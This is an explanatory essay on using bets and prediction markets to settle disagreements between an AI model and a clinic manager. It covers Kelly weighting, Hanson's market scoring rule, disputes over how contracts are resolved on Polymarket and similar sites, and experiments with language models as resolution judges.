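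This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Here it gives the probability that each side has the right model of the clinic, assuming that one of them does and that both were equally likely to be right at the start.

Betting with money produces the same numbers if both sides follow the Kelly rule, a formula for how much of one's wealth to stake. Staking everything on each favorable bet maximizes expected profit but almost certainly leads to ruin. The Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and so its long-run growth rate. At a price of m, someone whose probability p is above m stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on the event, and someone whose p is below m stakes (m − p)/m against it. In the table, each side has $100 and the price is 55 cents.

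| | Assistant | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction staked | 0.25/0.45 = 55.6% | 0.25/0.55 = 45.5% |
| Wealth if the rate exceeds 12% | $145.45 | $54.55 |
| Wealth if it does not | $44.44 | $155.56 |

The assistant ends up with 73% of the $200 in the first case and 22% in the second.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that, for any number of Kelly bettors, the price at which their bets balance is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Each result redistributes the wealth as Bayes' rule would redistribute probability, so a bettor who has predicted well has more effect on the next price. If the assistant wins the first bet, then gives another event a 60% chance while the user gives it 20%, the new price is 49 cents, compared with 40 cents if they were still equally rich.

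The same authors proved that such a market can't do much worse than its best member, even if an adversary picks the results. They measured performance by the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast of an event that occurs scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, and a 30% forecast scores −1.20. If two bettors start with equal wealth, the market's total score never falls more than ln 2 = 0.69 below the better bettor's, however many disputes they bet on.

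A jump from 50% to 73% after one result may seem hasty, and many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to staking the full amount with a belief somewhere between one's own and the market's. If both sides stake half, the assistant bets as though its probability were 67.5%, and its weight moves to 61% or 36%, depending on the result. The no-trade argument also supports moving partway toward the price. In an online sports contest cited in the same paper, a plain average of the predictions beat 99.7% of the participants.

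The weights can also change before the result is known if other traders move the price during the 90 days. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) treats each bettor's bankroll as a measure of credibility and updates it by valuing the bets at the current price. If the clinic's contract rose to 70 cents halfway through, the assistant's cash and contracts would be worth about $115, or 58% of the total.

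### Critch's shared robot

The same formula appears in a theorem about machines with two owners. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered a machine acting for two people with different goals and beliefs. He proved that if its policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for both people, the machine has to evaluate each person's interests using that person's own beliefs. It also has to shift priority over time toward whoever better predicts what it observes. With the clinic's forecasts and equal starting priorities, the shift would again be to 73% or 22%.

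In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Both would prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy and only 20 from an even split. A robot that gives their interests fixed weights can't follow this policy.

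Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with Critch, describes the machine as favoring the preferences of whoever's beliefs were more accurate. Unlike the Kelly and Bayesian weights above, which determined whose forecasts to trust, Critch's weights determine whose goals to serve. If the clinic built its assistant this way, a bad forecast about text messages could reduce the manager's influence over how to trade staff time against missed appointments. Critch notes that people often consider this mixing of "is" and "ought" a type error, but presents it as a consequence of Pareto optimality, not an assumption.

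A good reason to reject that consequence is that the cake deal, like Ann and Bill's oil bet, fails the no-betting condition. It beats an even split for Alice only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one-third. For the clinic, it seems wiser to let a good record increase the weight of someone's forecasts but not their say over priorities.

Critch's theorem also assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. It doesn't ensure that they report those beliefs honestly, a problem that he leaves for later work. (Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, returned to the problem of an agent with several principals.)

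### What an AI system can stake

An AI system can bet money if someone gives it an account, but whoever supplied the funds bears the losses. It can also stake points, a public score or its future influence. Experiments can partly determine whether any of these stakes affects the system's behavior.

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether other models would answer math and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, the predictors also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of an imaginary currency on each prediction and were told to finish with as much of it as possible. Their accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bettors improved more from the first round to the last, though partly because they had started worse.

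The size of the bets was more informative. Predictions with a stake of 1,000 or less were right 74% of the time, while those with 40,000 or more were right in 168 of 170 cases. So betting led the models to distinguish their strong predictions from their weak ones, even though the money was imaginary. But the models in the comparison group could answer only "yes" or "no", so asking them for a probability might have worked just as well.

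Stakes do not always reflect confidence. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents that bet on soccer matches. Grok's stakes closely followed its confidence, with a correlation of 0.85. Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100, so it had little room to stake more when it was more confident. Claude tended to stake more when it was less confident, because it put large sums on long shots that it thought the market had underpriced. These bets mostly lost.

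None of this shows that a model minds losing. An assistant without memory that loses a bet after 90 days will have no record of the loss in its next conversation. A loss can change the model if its developer uses the scores in training. Otherwise, its effect is that people who see the record trust the assistant less, which can happen whether or not the assistant cares. Similarly, a bet makes human bettors careful only if they care about their money, but under the Kelly rule a bad forecaster loses influence even if they don't mind losing.

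A useful record takes time to build, though. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public system that stores AI agents' forecasts and scores on a blockchain so that nobody can edit them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to reliably detect an agent whose Brier score is better than the market's by 0.02. At one dispute a week, a clinic would need almost seven years to collect that many. Larger differences in skill take fewer forecasts to detect, and a developer could pool the results from thousands of clinics, but the manager's own record would remain short.

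### When money is worth more in one outcome

Odds can also mislead because people care about money more in some circumstances than in others. Suppose missed appointments would leave the clinic short of cash, so that the manager values a dollar twice as much if the rate exceeds 12%. The manager still believes that the chance is 30%. But a contract that pays in the bad case is now a kind of insurance, and the manager will buy it at any price up to

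(0.3 × 2)/(0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.46.

Someone who sees only the bets can't tell this manager from one who believes the chance is 46% and values money equally in both cases. Hanson notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) that choices depend on probabilities and values together, so nobody can separate the two without further assumptions.

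The price may even lie outside the range of the traders' beliefs. If the assistant thought the chance was 40% and cared only about expected winnings, it would sell to the manager at 43 cents. The price would then be higher than either trader's estimate of the probability, and the buyer would be the one who thought the event less likely.

Smaller bets don't solve this problem, because the manager values even one cent twice as much in the bad case. Betting with points instead of money helps, as long as the points aren't worth more in one outcome than in the other. Hanson says people have used scoring rules successfully in weather and economic forecasting without worrying much about this problem. A clinic manager is a harder case than a weather forecaster, because a forecaster's income rarely depends on the weather.

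### A market maker for many traders

When other people join in, each trader needs someone to take the other side of the bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues' wealth-weighted average assumes that there are enough traders, but a question about one clinic may not attract them. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. Nobody sensible will bet against that person, so the price in an ordinary market never reflects the information.

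A sponsor could pay the informed person for a good forecast, for example according to the log score, which is a constant plus b × ln(r). Here r is the probability the person gave to what happened, and b sets the size of the payments. As with the Brier score, someone who wants to maximize their expected payment should report the probability they actually believe. But if ten people give ten different forecasts, the sponsor has to pay all of them and still doesn't have a single number.

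Hanson's solution, the market scoring rule, has people take turns changing one shared forecast. Anyone who changes it receives the payment for the new forecast but must cover the payment owed to the previous forecaster. Someone who moves the probability from r to p gets b ln(p/r) if the event happens and b ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. One of these amounts is always negative, so changing the forecast is a bet. The sponsor pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last, however many people contribute in between.

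Traders can use the logarithmic version without knowing anything about scores, because it is equivalent to buying contracts from an automated market maker. Let y be the number of contracts sold that pay $1 if the event happens, and n the number sold that pay $1 if it doesn't. The market maker keeps track of

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of a "yes" contract is e^(y/b)/(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), which starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy.

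Suppose the clinic's owner sponsors a market with b = 100, and the assistant buys contracts to move the price from 50 cents to 80. The price reaches 80 cents when e^(y/100) = 4, so the assistant must buy 100 ln 4 = 138.6 contracts. This raises C from 100 ln 2 = $69.3 to 100 ln 5 = $160.9, so the purchase costs $91.6, or about 66 cents per contract. If the rate exceeds 12%, the contracts pay $138.6 and the assistant gains $47.0. Otherwise it loses the $91.6. The next table shows why an assistant that estimates an 80% chance should stop at 80 cents.

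| Final price | Contracts bought | Cost (loss if wrong) | Gain if right | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | 84.7 | $51.1 | $33.6 | $16.7 |
| 80 cents | 138.6 | $91.6 | $47.0 | $19.3 |
| 90 cents | 219.7 | $160.9 | $58.8 | $14.8 |

If the manager then pushes the price down to 30 cents, the manager gains $125.3 if the rate stays at or below 12% and loses $98.1 if it goes above. Over the two trades, the owner makes about $51 if the rate exceeds 12% and loses about $34 otherwise, just as if someone had moved the price directly from 50 cents to 30. The assistant may then want to push the price back up. This can continue until one of them changes their mind, runs out of money or doesn't want to risk more, so the final price may depend on who has the larger budget.

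The owner's loss can't exceed b ln 2, or $69.3 here. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that such a limit holds even if the traders are perfectly informed. For a question with more than two possible answers, *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the cap as b times the logarithm of the number of answers. A market on four ranges of the missed-appointment rate could therefore cost the owner up to $138.6.

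A larger b makes the price harder to move but increases the amount the owner can lose. With b = 10, the owner risks $7, and anyone can move the price from 50 cents to 80 for $9. With b = 1,000, the owner risks $693, and the same move costs $916. A different formula doesn't avoid this trade-off. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) shows that for a given maximum loss, no market maker in the class it studies is harder to move than all the others at every price.

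Manifold, a large prediction market site, has used another formula, which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) describe in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* The market maker holds a stock of "yes" and "no" contracts and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. If it starts with 100 of each, a trader who moves the price of "yes" from 50 cents to 80 pays $100 and gets 150 "yes" contracts, close to the result under Hanson's rule with b = 100. The sponsor can lose almost all of the $100 that the initial stock costs.

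### Who would trade on one clinic

The people most likely to know something about the clinic's missed appointments are its receptionists, managers of clinics that have already made the switch, and perhaps the company that sells the text-messaging system. Some of them have a stake in the decision, which gives them a reason to try to move the market price. Without a subsidy, they could profit only at one another's expense, so by the no-trade argument each would have reason to be suspicious of the others' offers.

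A subsidy changes this because the sponsor expects to lose money. Someone with information not yet reflected in the price can therefore expect to profit without finding a less informed person to bet against. In the example with b = 100, an assistant that is right about the 80% chance has an expected gain of $19.3. That might persuade a receptionist to report what patients say about text messages, but it wouldn't persuade another clinic's manager to spend a day going through old records. At b = 1,000 the expected gain is $193, which might be enough, so a subsidy can pay people to find new information as well as to reveal what they already know.

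Two features of the clinic's market reduce the incentive. The first person to correct the price gets most of the reward, so a receptionist who confirms the assistant's 80% earns nothing. The contract is also conditional, so if traders think there is only a 50% chance that the clinic will switch to text messages, their expected profit falls by half.

AI systems could make small markets more practical, since they can study a question for much less than a person earns in a day. But ten copies of one model using the same records are likely to make the same mistakes. Their trades would add money to the market but not much information, so the price would look better tested than it was. A sponsor would do better to spend the subsidy on traders with different sources.

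Even with a good price, the manager doesn't learn why text messages might fail. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of Hanson's rule that also pays traders for submitting evidence. As good evidence accumulates, the market maker lowers b, which makes the price easier to move. The proposal is theoretical. It relies on a language model to check the evidence, and traders can challenge the model's rulings by putting up a stake. In the clinic's case, a trader might submit another clinic's attendance records, and the manager could check whether the two clinics' patients were similar.

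## Deciding who won the bet

A trader who is right about the clinic can still lose the bet if the ruling at the end of the 90 days is wrong.

Deciding who won starts before anyone trades, when the parties write the question and name a source for the answer. After the event, someone proposes a ruling, the other side can appeal, and the winner collects. Careless wording in the question often goes unnoticed until the ruling.

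### When is an appointment missed?

Suppose the contract says only that it pays $1 if "the missed-appointment rate exceeds 12%". The clinic books 1,000 appointments over the 90 days. In 118 cases the patient neither comes nor calls, and in another 40 the patient calls that morning to reschedule. Whether the contract pays depends on how the clinic counts the rescheduled visits.

| Rescheduled visits | Missed | Total | Rate | Contract pays |
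|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as missed | 158 | 1,000 | 15.8% | $1 |
| Count as kept | 118 | 1,000 | 11.8% | $0 |
| Drop out of the count | 118 | 960 | 12.3% | $1 |

All three readings make sense. A patient who reschedules at the last minute leaves a slot the clinic probably can't fill, but the patient did call and will still see a doctor. The assistant, which bought the contract for 55 cents, loses its money only on the second reading.

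Naming a source can settle the matter if the source has its own definition. If the contract refers to the scheduling system's 90-day report, the parties can look up how the software treats rescheduled visits before they bet. They also need a rule for what happens if the source is late or unclear. Polymarket, a large exchange where people trade with cryptocurrency, tied its contract on the 2024 US presidential election to the Associated Press, Fox and NBC. Shortly before the vote, it warned traders that they might have to wait until the inauguration for their money (Lake, 2024, *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts*).

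Sources also revise their figures. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Kalshi, a US exchange, settled a contract on the size of the Oscars audience. Kalshi had promised to use the number that a major news source published. *The New York Times* printed one figure within minutes of the show and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first, and traders who had correctly predicted the final figure lost.

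### Who gives the ruling

At Kalshi, employees check the outcome against the sources named in the contract, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. This is quick, and traders know who is responsible for the decision, but they have to trust a single company.

Polymarket leaves most rulings to its users. According to its documentation, anyone can propose a ruling by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the ruling stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A challenger must post the same amount, and the challenge leads to a second proposal. If that is also challenged, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA debate the question online and then vote. Questions that go to a vote take four to six days in total.

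UMA holders who vote with the minority lose tokens to those in the majority. The system therefore pays people to predict how others will vote, and relies on most of them expecting the true answer to win. *Mantic Monday* notes that voters also have an incentive to be accurate because their tokens would lose value if traders stopped trusting the votes. Both incentives are weakest when the truth is unclear. Voters may also have bet on the contract they are ruling on.

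On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually also judges the answer. This costs nothing, and the writer knows what the question was supposed to mean. But either the assistant or the manager would write the clinic's contract, and both have a stake in the answer.

A judge can also cancel an unclear contract and refund everyone. That seems fair for a bet between two parties, but if every dispute led to a refund, the loser would always dispute the result. A bond like Polymarket's discourages this, and the clinic could use points for the same purpose.

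### The Venezuelan election contract

On July 28, 2024, Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro ran for reelection against Edmundo González. Polymarket had a contract that paid $1 if Maduro won. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a blog post from the following days, reprints the contract's rules. The primary source would be "official information from Venezuela, however a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice." If nobody knew the result by the end of the year, the contract would pay nothing.

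The rules didn't cover a conflict between official information and credible reporting, although such a conflict was easy to foresee. The UN had said that Venezuela's previous presidential election, in 2018, did not meet even minimal conditions for a credible vote.

GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* reports that the electoral council, which sides with Maduro, declared him the winner by about 51% to 44%. The contract had been trading at 75 to 80 cents and jumped to 95, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*. But the council did not release the tally sheets to support its result. The opposition said it had more than 83% of them and that they showed a clear win for González. The head of the Carter Center's observer mission, which the council had invited, also concluded that González had won.

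Polymarket first ruled for Maduro, and CriptoNoticias reports that the ruling then went to review. While token holders argued over the words "primary" and "however", the price of Maduro contracts fell to 63 cents around the time the US government recognized González as the winner. It recovered to 75 cents on August 2 and was down to 57 on August 5. By the next day the token holders had ruled for González, citing credible reports, and the Maduro contracts were worthless. Traders had bet about $6.1 million.

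Few people following the dispute thought Maduro had really received more votes. The 57-cent price was mostly a forecast of how token holders would interpret a sentence, so reading it as the probability that Maduro had won the election would have been a mistake.

Other sites reached the opposite result. Manifold's question defined the winner as whoever the electoral council declared, so it resolved to Maduro. Metaculus, a forecasting site, also ruled for Maduro, though its wording ("official results" or "other credible sources") was about as loose as Polymarket's. The blogger believed the official result was fraudulent but would still have resolved Polymarket's question to Maduro because of the word "primary" in its rules.

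Either ruling was defensible because the contract combined two questions: who received the most votes, and whom the authorities would declare the winner. Traders could have bet on each question in a separate contract, with no need for a "however" clause.

### A sale announced one day late

Two years after the disagreement over the Venezuelan election, Polymarket traders fought over how to settle a bet on a sale that nobody disputed. The bet was on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's bitcoin-holding company, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million in the last week of May and disclosed the sale on June 1. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), two proposed rulings of "No" were each challenged, and the final vote was 98.6% for "No".

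Under the original rules, the contract paid if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline. Galaxy, a crypto finance company, points out that these rules didn't require the sale to be announced by then. But on June 1 Polymarket added a note to the contract: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." One trader claimed to have lost $500,000 by buying "Yes" that day, when the sale was already public. Le (2026) reports in *Polymarket Resolves Strategy Bitcoin Sale Dispute* that a parallel contract with a June deadline paid "Yes".

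Polymarket's documentation allows such clarifications as long as they don't change the question's fundamental intent. This one doesn't seem to meet that standard, since it turned a question about a sale into a question about news of a sale.

Better drafting would have prevented the problem. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, describes a contract on whether a magnitude 7.0 earthquake would occur before August 2025. The quake had to happen by the deadline, but the US Geological Survey had another week to list it. After a listing, the contract stayed open for 24 hours in case the agency revised the magnitude. The clinic's contract also needs two dates. Because a receptionist might record Friday's missed visits on Monday, the contract should count visits scheduled through day 90 but take the figures from the records as they stand on, say, day 100.

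### How often people dispute a ruling

Disputes are rare on Polymarket as a whole. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputes among 140,582 listings, or 0.4%. Their total includes markets that were still open, which makes the rate look lower. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA's process. None of these figures is an error rate, because challengers can be wrong and bad rulings can go unchallenged.

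Ambiguity is probably a greater risk in a bet between an assistant and its user. Many Polymarket contracts concern sports scores or prices that anyone can look up, whereas people bet with an assistant because they already disagree. The blog post on Venezuela makes a similar point about controversial events, where ambiguity is most likely and a trusted answer would be most valuable. A commenter on the post guessed that a third of Metaculus's questions about AI, and two-thirds of Manifold's, were significantly ambiguous.

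The possibility of an arbitrary ruling also distorts the price beforehand. Suppose traders see an 80% chance that the clinic's rate will exceed 12%, but also a 10% chance of a dispute that each side is equally likely to win. The contract is then worth 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 77 cents. If the chance of such a dispute is 40%, the contract is worth 68 cents, and the manager may wrongly conclude that traders are more optimistic about text messages than they are.

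Asking an AI model to check a bet's wording may not help much. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket contracts, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to predict which ones had. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that disputes depend more on later events and conflicting reports than on visible flaws in the rules.

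### Language models as judges

Models did better at ruling on disputes that had already begun. Wen and colleagues had five models search the web and rule on 259 disputed contracts. The most successful, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final ruling in 89.6% of cases, and the least successful in 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with UMA, which isn't always right. Many traders still reject the final "No" in one of the best-known disputes, over whether a dark jacket and trousers that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky wore to a NATO summit counted as a suit. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but the arguments on both sides were already public by then.

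Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models judge outcomes better than one. (In this industry, an "oracle" is whatever reports an outcome to a market.) Kota used 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi markets that had closed since May 2025. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources, and three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, all read the same sources. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the tables, and both are well behind today's best models.

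Each model matched Kalshi's ruling 81% to 82% of the time. A majority vote matched it 82.9% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence matched it 83.4% of the time. Always answering "No" would have matched it 59% of the time.

In a second version, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers before the final vote. Accuracy fell to 76.1%, but most of the drop must have arisen before the discussion started. Models changed only 88 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, and a net loss of two answers can't account for a drop of almost seven percentage points. The counts therefore don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The experiment gives no reason to add a discussion, but it's only weak evidence that discussion does harm.

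Accuracy also varied by subject. The weighted vote got 93% of sports questions right, but only 66% of those on cryptocurrency and 58% of those on companies. Many errors came from the models treating a lack of confirmation as evidence that something hadn't happened. One question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level during a period that had since ended. The search had returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered "No", although the index had passed the level. In another case, the sources implied that a budget bill would cut about $825 billion from Medicaid, more than the $800 billion in the contract. All three models again answered "No" because no source stated that the bill had become law, although it had.

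The panel was most useful for showing which rulings to trust.

| Panel's answer | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split two to one | 211 | about 58% |

Kota suggests letting the models settle the first group and sending the rest, 53% of the questions, to people. The confidence threshold came from the same 1,189 questions, so results on new questions might be somewhat worse.

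### Fixing the judge in advance

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that a contract should specify its AI judge from the start, including the exact version of the model, the prompt and the sources it may consult. A blockchain would store these details so that nobody could change them. Traders could inspect the judge before betting, and unlike a token holder, it would have no money on the outcome. Hall is not a disinterested party, since he works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in this field.

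It would have prevented Polymarket's late change to the Strategy contract. Hall accepts that models make mistakes and that people could plant false stories in the sources a model reads. But Hall thinks a judge can be imperfect as long as it is predictable, because traders can allow for its tendencies in the price. That may be enough for traders, but not for someone who wants to learn the event's probability from the price. Hall complains that bad rulings turn prices into a mixture of that probability and guesses about the judge, and a model with predictable errors would do the same.

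Even with a fixed model and prompt, the ruling can vary. Wen and colleagues asked each question three times, and Qwen Max gave the same ruling every time for 96% of the contracts, but GPT-4o did so for only 64%. The developer may also withdraw the chosen model before the 90 days end, unless the parties can run their own copy. And a model chosen months earlier may treat news from after its training as false, as Gemini 3 did when told that the year was 2025.

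### When the judge makes the assistant's mistake

A model that judges a bet may make the same mistake as a bettor that is also an AI system, though it has no obvious reason to do so when both bettors are people. Suppose an assistant betting against a manager interprets "missed" as including rescheduled visits, and the judge is another copy of the same model. The judge will probably interpret the word the same way, without trying to favor the assistant. The assistant also has an advantage when it agrees to the bet, because it can predict the judge's interpretation better than the manager can.

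Choosing a judge from another developer helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. In Kota's experiment, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models were each right about 82% of the time. With independent errors, an answer they agreed on would have had about a 95% chance of being right. But the DeepSeek model was also wrong on 65% of the questions that the OpenAI model got wrong, so the chance was only about 87%. If the judge always gave the same answer as the assistant, its agreement would leave the chance at 82%.

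In the pairs of models Kota compared, when the first model was wrong, the second repeated its error 63% to 77% of the time. A manager who was right could therefore lose about two rulings in three, even if a different company had built the judge. The figure for a clinic might be lower, because Kota's models all read the same search results, and a gap in those results misled all of them. A judge that did its own search and saw the manager's evidence would be more likely to notice the error. Two copies of one model would presumably share even more errors, though Kota didn't test this.

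The most reliable remedy is to leave the judge nothing to interpret. Polymarket settles some contracts on cryptocurrency prices with a formula that compares the average price at two set times, so the same data always give the same result and nobody votes. The clinic could similarly write the database query for missed appointments before the bet and run it on day 100. The assistant's reading of "missed" would then not matter, provided that the manager understood the query when agreeing to it. A mechanical rule can still produce an odd result. Hall describes a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, whose outcome depended on a federal agency's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the site didn't change until the next day, and traders who had picked the 12th lost.

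If the question needs interpretation, agreeing on a judge beforehand stops either side from choosing a favorable one later, but it doesn't address shared errors unless the parties also test the judge. They could write 20 imaginary cases, such as a patient who reschedules that morning or one who arrives after the doctor has left, and see how the judge rules on each. The manager would then find out about an unwelcome interpretation while the parties could still change the contract.

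A panel of models from different developers can also help identify which questions need a human judge. In Kota's data, a split vote was a good sign that a question needed one. Agreement was less informative, since more than half of the majority vote's errors came from unanimous panels. Even among the unanimous and confident rulings, 12 of 563 were wrong. A user who bets against an AI system should therefore be able to appeal to a person even if every model on the panel agrees with the assistant.

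Human judges have problems too. Hall cites the committees that decide whether a company has defaulted on its debt, and so whether credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, pay out. Their members come from major firms in that market, and critics accuse them of secrecy and conflicts of interest. A clinic can avoid most of these problems by asking someone with no stake, perhaps the manager of another clinic, to read the contract and the records without knowing who bet on what. That person should decide before consulting any AI model, because the model might make the same mistake as the assistant and mislead them.

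## Disputes that no outcome will settle in time

The clinic can settle its bet on missed appointments because it has the records by day 100. For other disputes, the records may be years away or may never exist. The assistant and the manager might disagree about the town's population in ten years, about a disaster that would destroy the clinic, or about what would have happened if the clinic had kept its phone calls. They can still bet on such questions, but either the bet has to stay in force for years or something other than the outcome has to determine who gets paid.

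### Waiting ten years

Suppose the clinic is considering a long lease on a second building. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the town will have fewer than 20,000 residents in ten years, too few to support a second building. At that probability, a contract that pays $1 if this happens has an expected payout of 80 cents. But money that earns 5% a year grows by a factor of 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 over ten years, so the contract is worth only 0.80/1.63 = 49 cents today. Anyone who reads this price as a probability will think traders put the chance at about 50%, even if the traders agree with the assistant.

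The problem is worse if the two sides of each bet must together put up the $1 that the winner will receive. By the same calculation, a "no" contract is worth 0.20/1.63 = 12 cents. Traders who put the probability of "yes" at 80% will buy "yes" only below 49 cents and "no" only below 12 cents, which is when "yes" costs more than 88 cents. The price of "yes" could stay anywhere between 49 and 88 cents for years, and these traders would have no reason to trade.

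The usual fix is to invest the stakes. If the $1 sits in an account that pays 5% a year, the winner collects $1.63 after ten years, and an 80% chance of that is worth 80 cents today. The interest exactly compensates only traders who would otherwise earn 5%. Someone who could earn 8% elsewhere would pay about 60 cents for the same bet. Points don't need interest, since nobody can invest them, but few people will work hard for points they might win in ten years.

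### Bets that nobody could collect

Interest doesn't help if the winner can't collect. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a company that asks a forecaster for the probability that it will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. If the company goes bankrupt, it won't pay, so the forecaster does best to answer zero, whatever the real risk. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem.

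This is an extreme case of money being worth more in one outcome than another, as it was for the manager who bought a contract as insurance. By the same formula, someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, but would have no use for a dollar afterward, will pay (0.1 × 0)/(0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0 for a contract that pays out if it happens, so a price of zero is compatible with almost any belief about the risk.

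Two people can get around this by having the skeptic pay first. Suppose one person thinks the chance of a catastrophe this decade is 10% and the other thinks it is 1%. The skeptic hands over 95 cents now and gets $1 back if the decade passes safely. Ignoring interest, the worried person expects to repay 90 cents and the skeptic expects to receive 99 cents. But this is a loan, so its terms also depend on interest rates and on whether the skeptic trusts the borrower to repay. They could also bet on something that will happen sooner, such as the risk estimate that an expert panel will publish next year. The price is then a forecast of the panel's opinion, which may be wrong.

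### Investigating a random sample

Some questions can be answered, but only at great expense. Suppose the assistant has summarized 200 patient histories and the manager doubts that the summaries are complete. A doctor would need two hours to check each one. The two sides can bet on all 200 summaries, then pick ten at random for the doctor to check and refund the bets on the rest.

Lehmann explains why a rule such as the Brier score still rewards honesty when a check is not certain. A 5% chance of a check multiplies every expected payment by 0.05, so the best report stays the same. But the incentive is 20 times weaker, so someone who would study a summary carefully for $1 now needs about $20 at stake. Lehmann suggests the method for forecasting which of ten scientific studies would replicate, when there may be money to repeat only one.

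The choice must be random and come after the bets. If the doctor always picked short histories, nobody would have a reason to study the long ones.

In 2024 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different way to limit how many questions people have to judge. AI systems would trade on many small questions, such as whether a website is a scam, for stakes too low to interest human traders. They would also handle the first rounds of any dispute about the answer. People would rule only on disputes that had escalated, with both sides committing more and more money.

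This directs human effort to the questions that traders disagree about. But if every AI trader makes the same mistake, such as approving a summary that leaves out an allergy, the case never reaches a human. Random checks would sometimes catch these mistakes, so the clinic could ask its doctor to review five disputed summaries and five random ones.

### Scoring traders against a later trader

Some questions can't be fully answered by any investigation. Suppose the clinic switched from phone calls to text messages in January, and missed appointments then rose from 11% to 14%. The assistant is 80% sure that the switch caused most of the rise. The manager blames a flu outbreak and gives the assistant's explanation only a 30% chance of being right. Nobody can observe how many appointments patients would have missed that winter if the clinic had kept using phone calls.

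One approach scores people's answers against each other. The simplest version pays two people when their answers match, but this rewards them for guessing what most people would say. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photo is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because the other person probably doesn't know the species.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes comparing each trader's forecast with that of a better-informed trader. Traders take turns changing a shared forecast, as in Hanson's market scoring rule, and after each turn the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last trader's forecast then replaces the outcome. If it is 75%, every "yes" contract pays 75 cents. The final few traders receive a flat fee instead of being scored.

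In the earlier example of Hanson's rule, the assistant moved the price from 50 cents to 80 cents by buying 138.6 contracts for $91.6. If the final forecast is 75%, those contracts pay $104.0 and the assistant gains $12.3. If the final forecast is 40%, they pay $55.5 and the assistant loses $36.2.

The last trader's forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because that trader has seen all the earlier forecasts and has some information of their own. Being last also gives the trader a lot of power. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that closing the market at a random time prevents abuse, since traders learn that they were last only when it is too late to exploit it.

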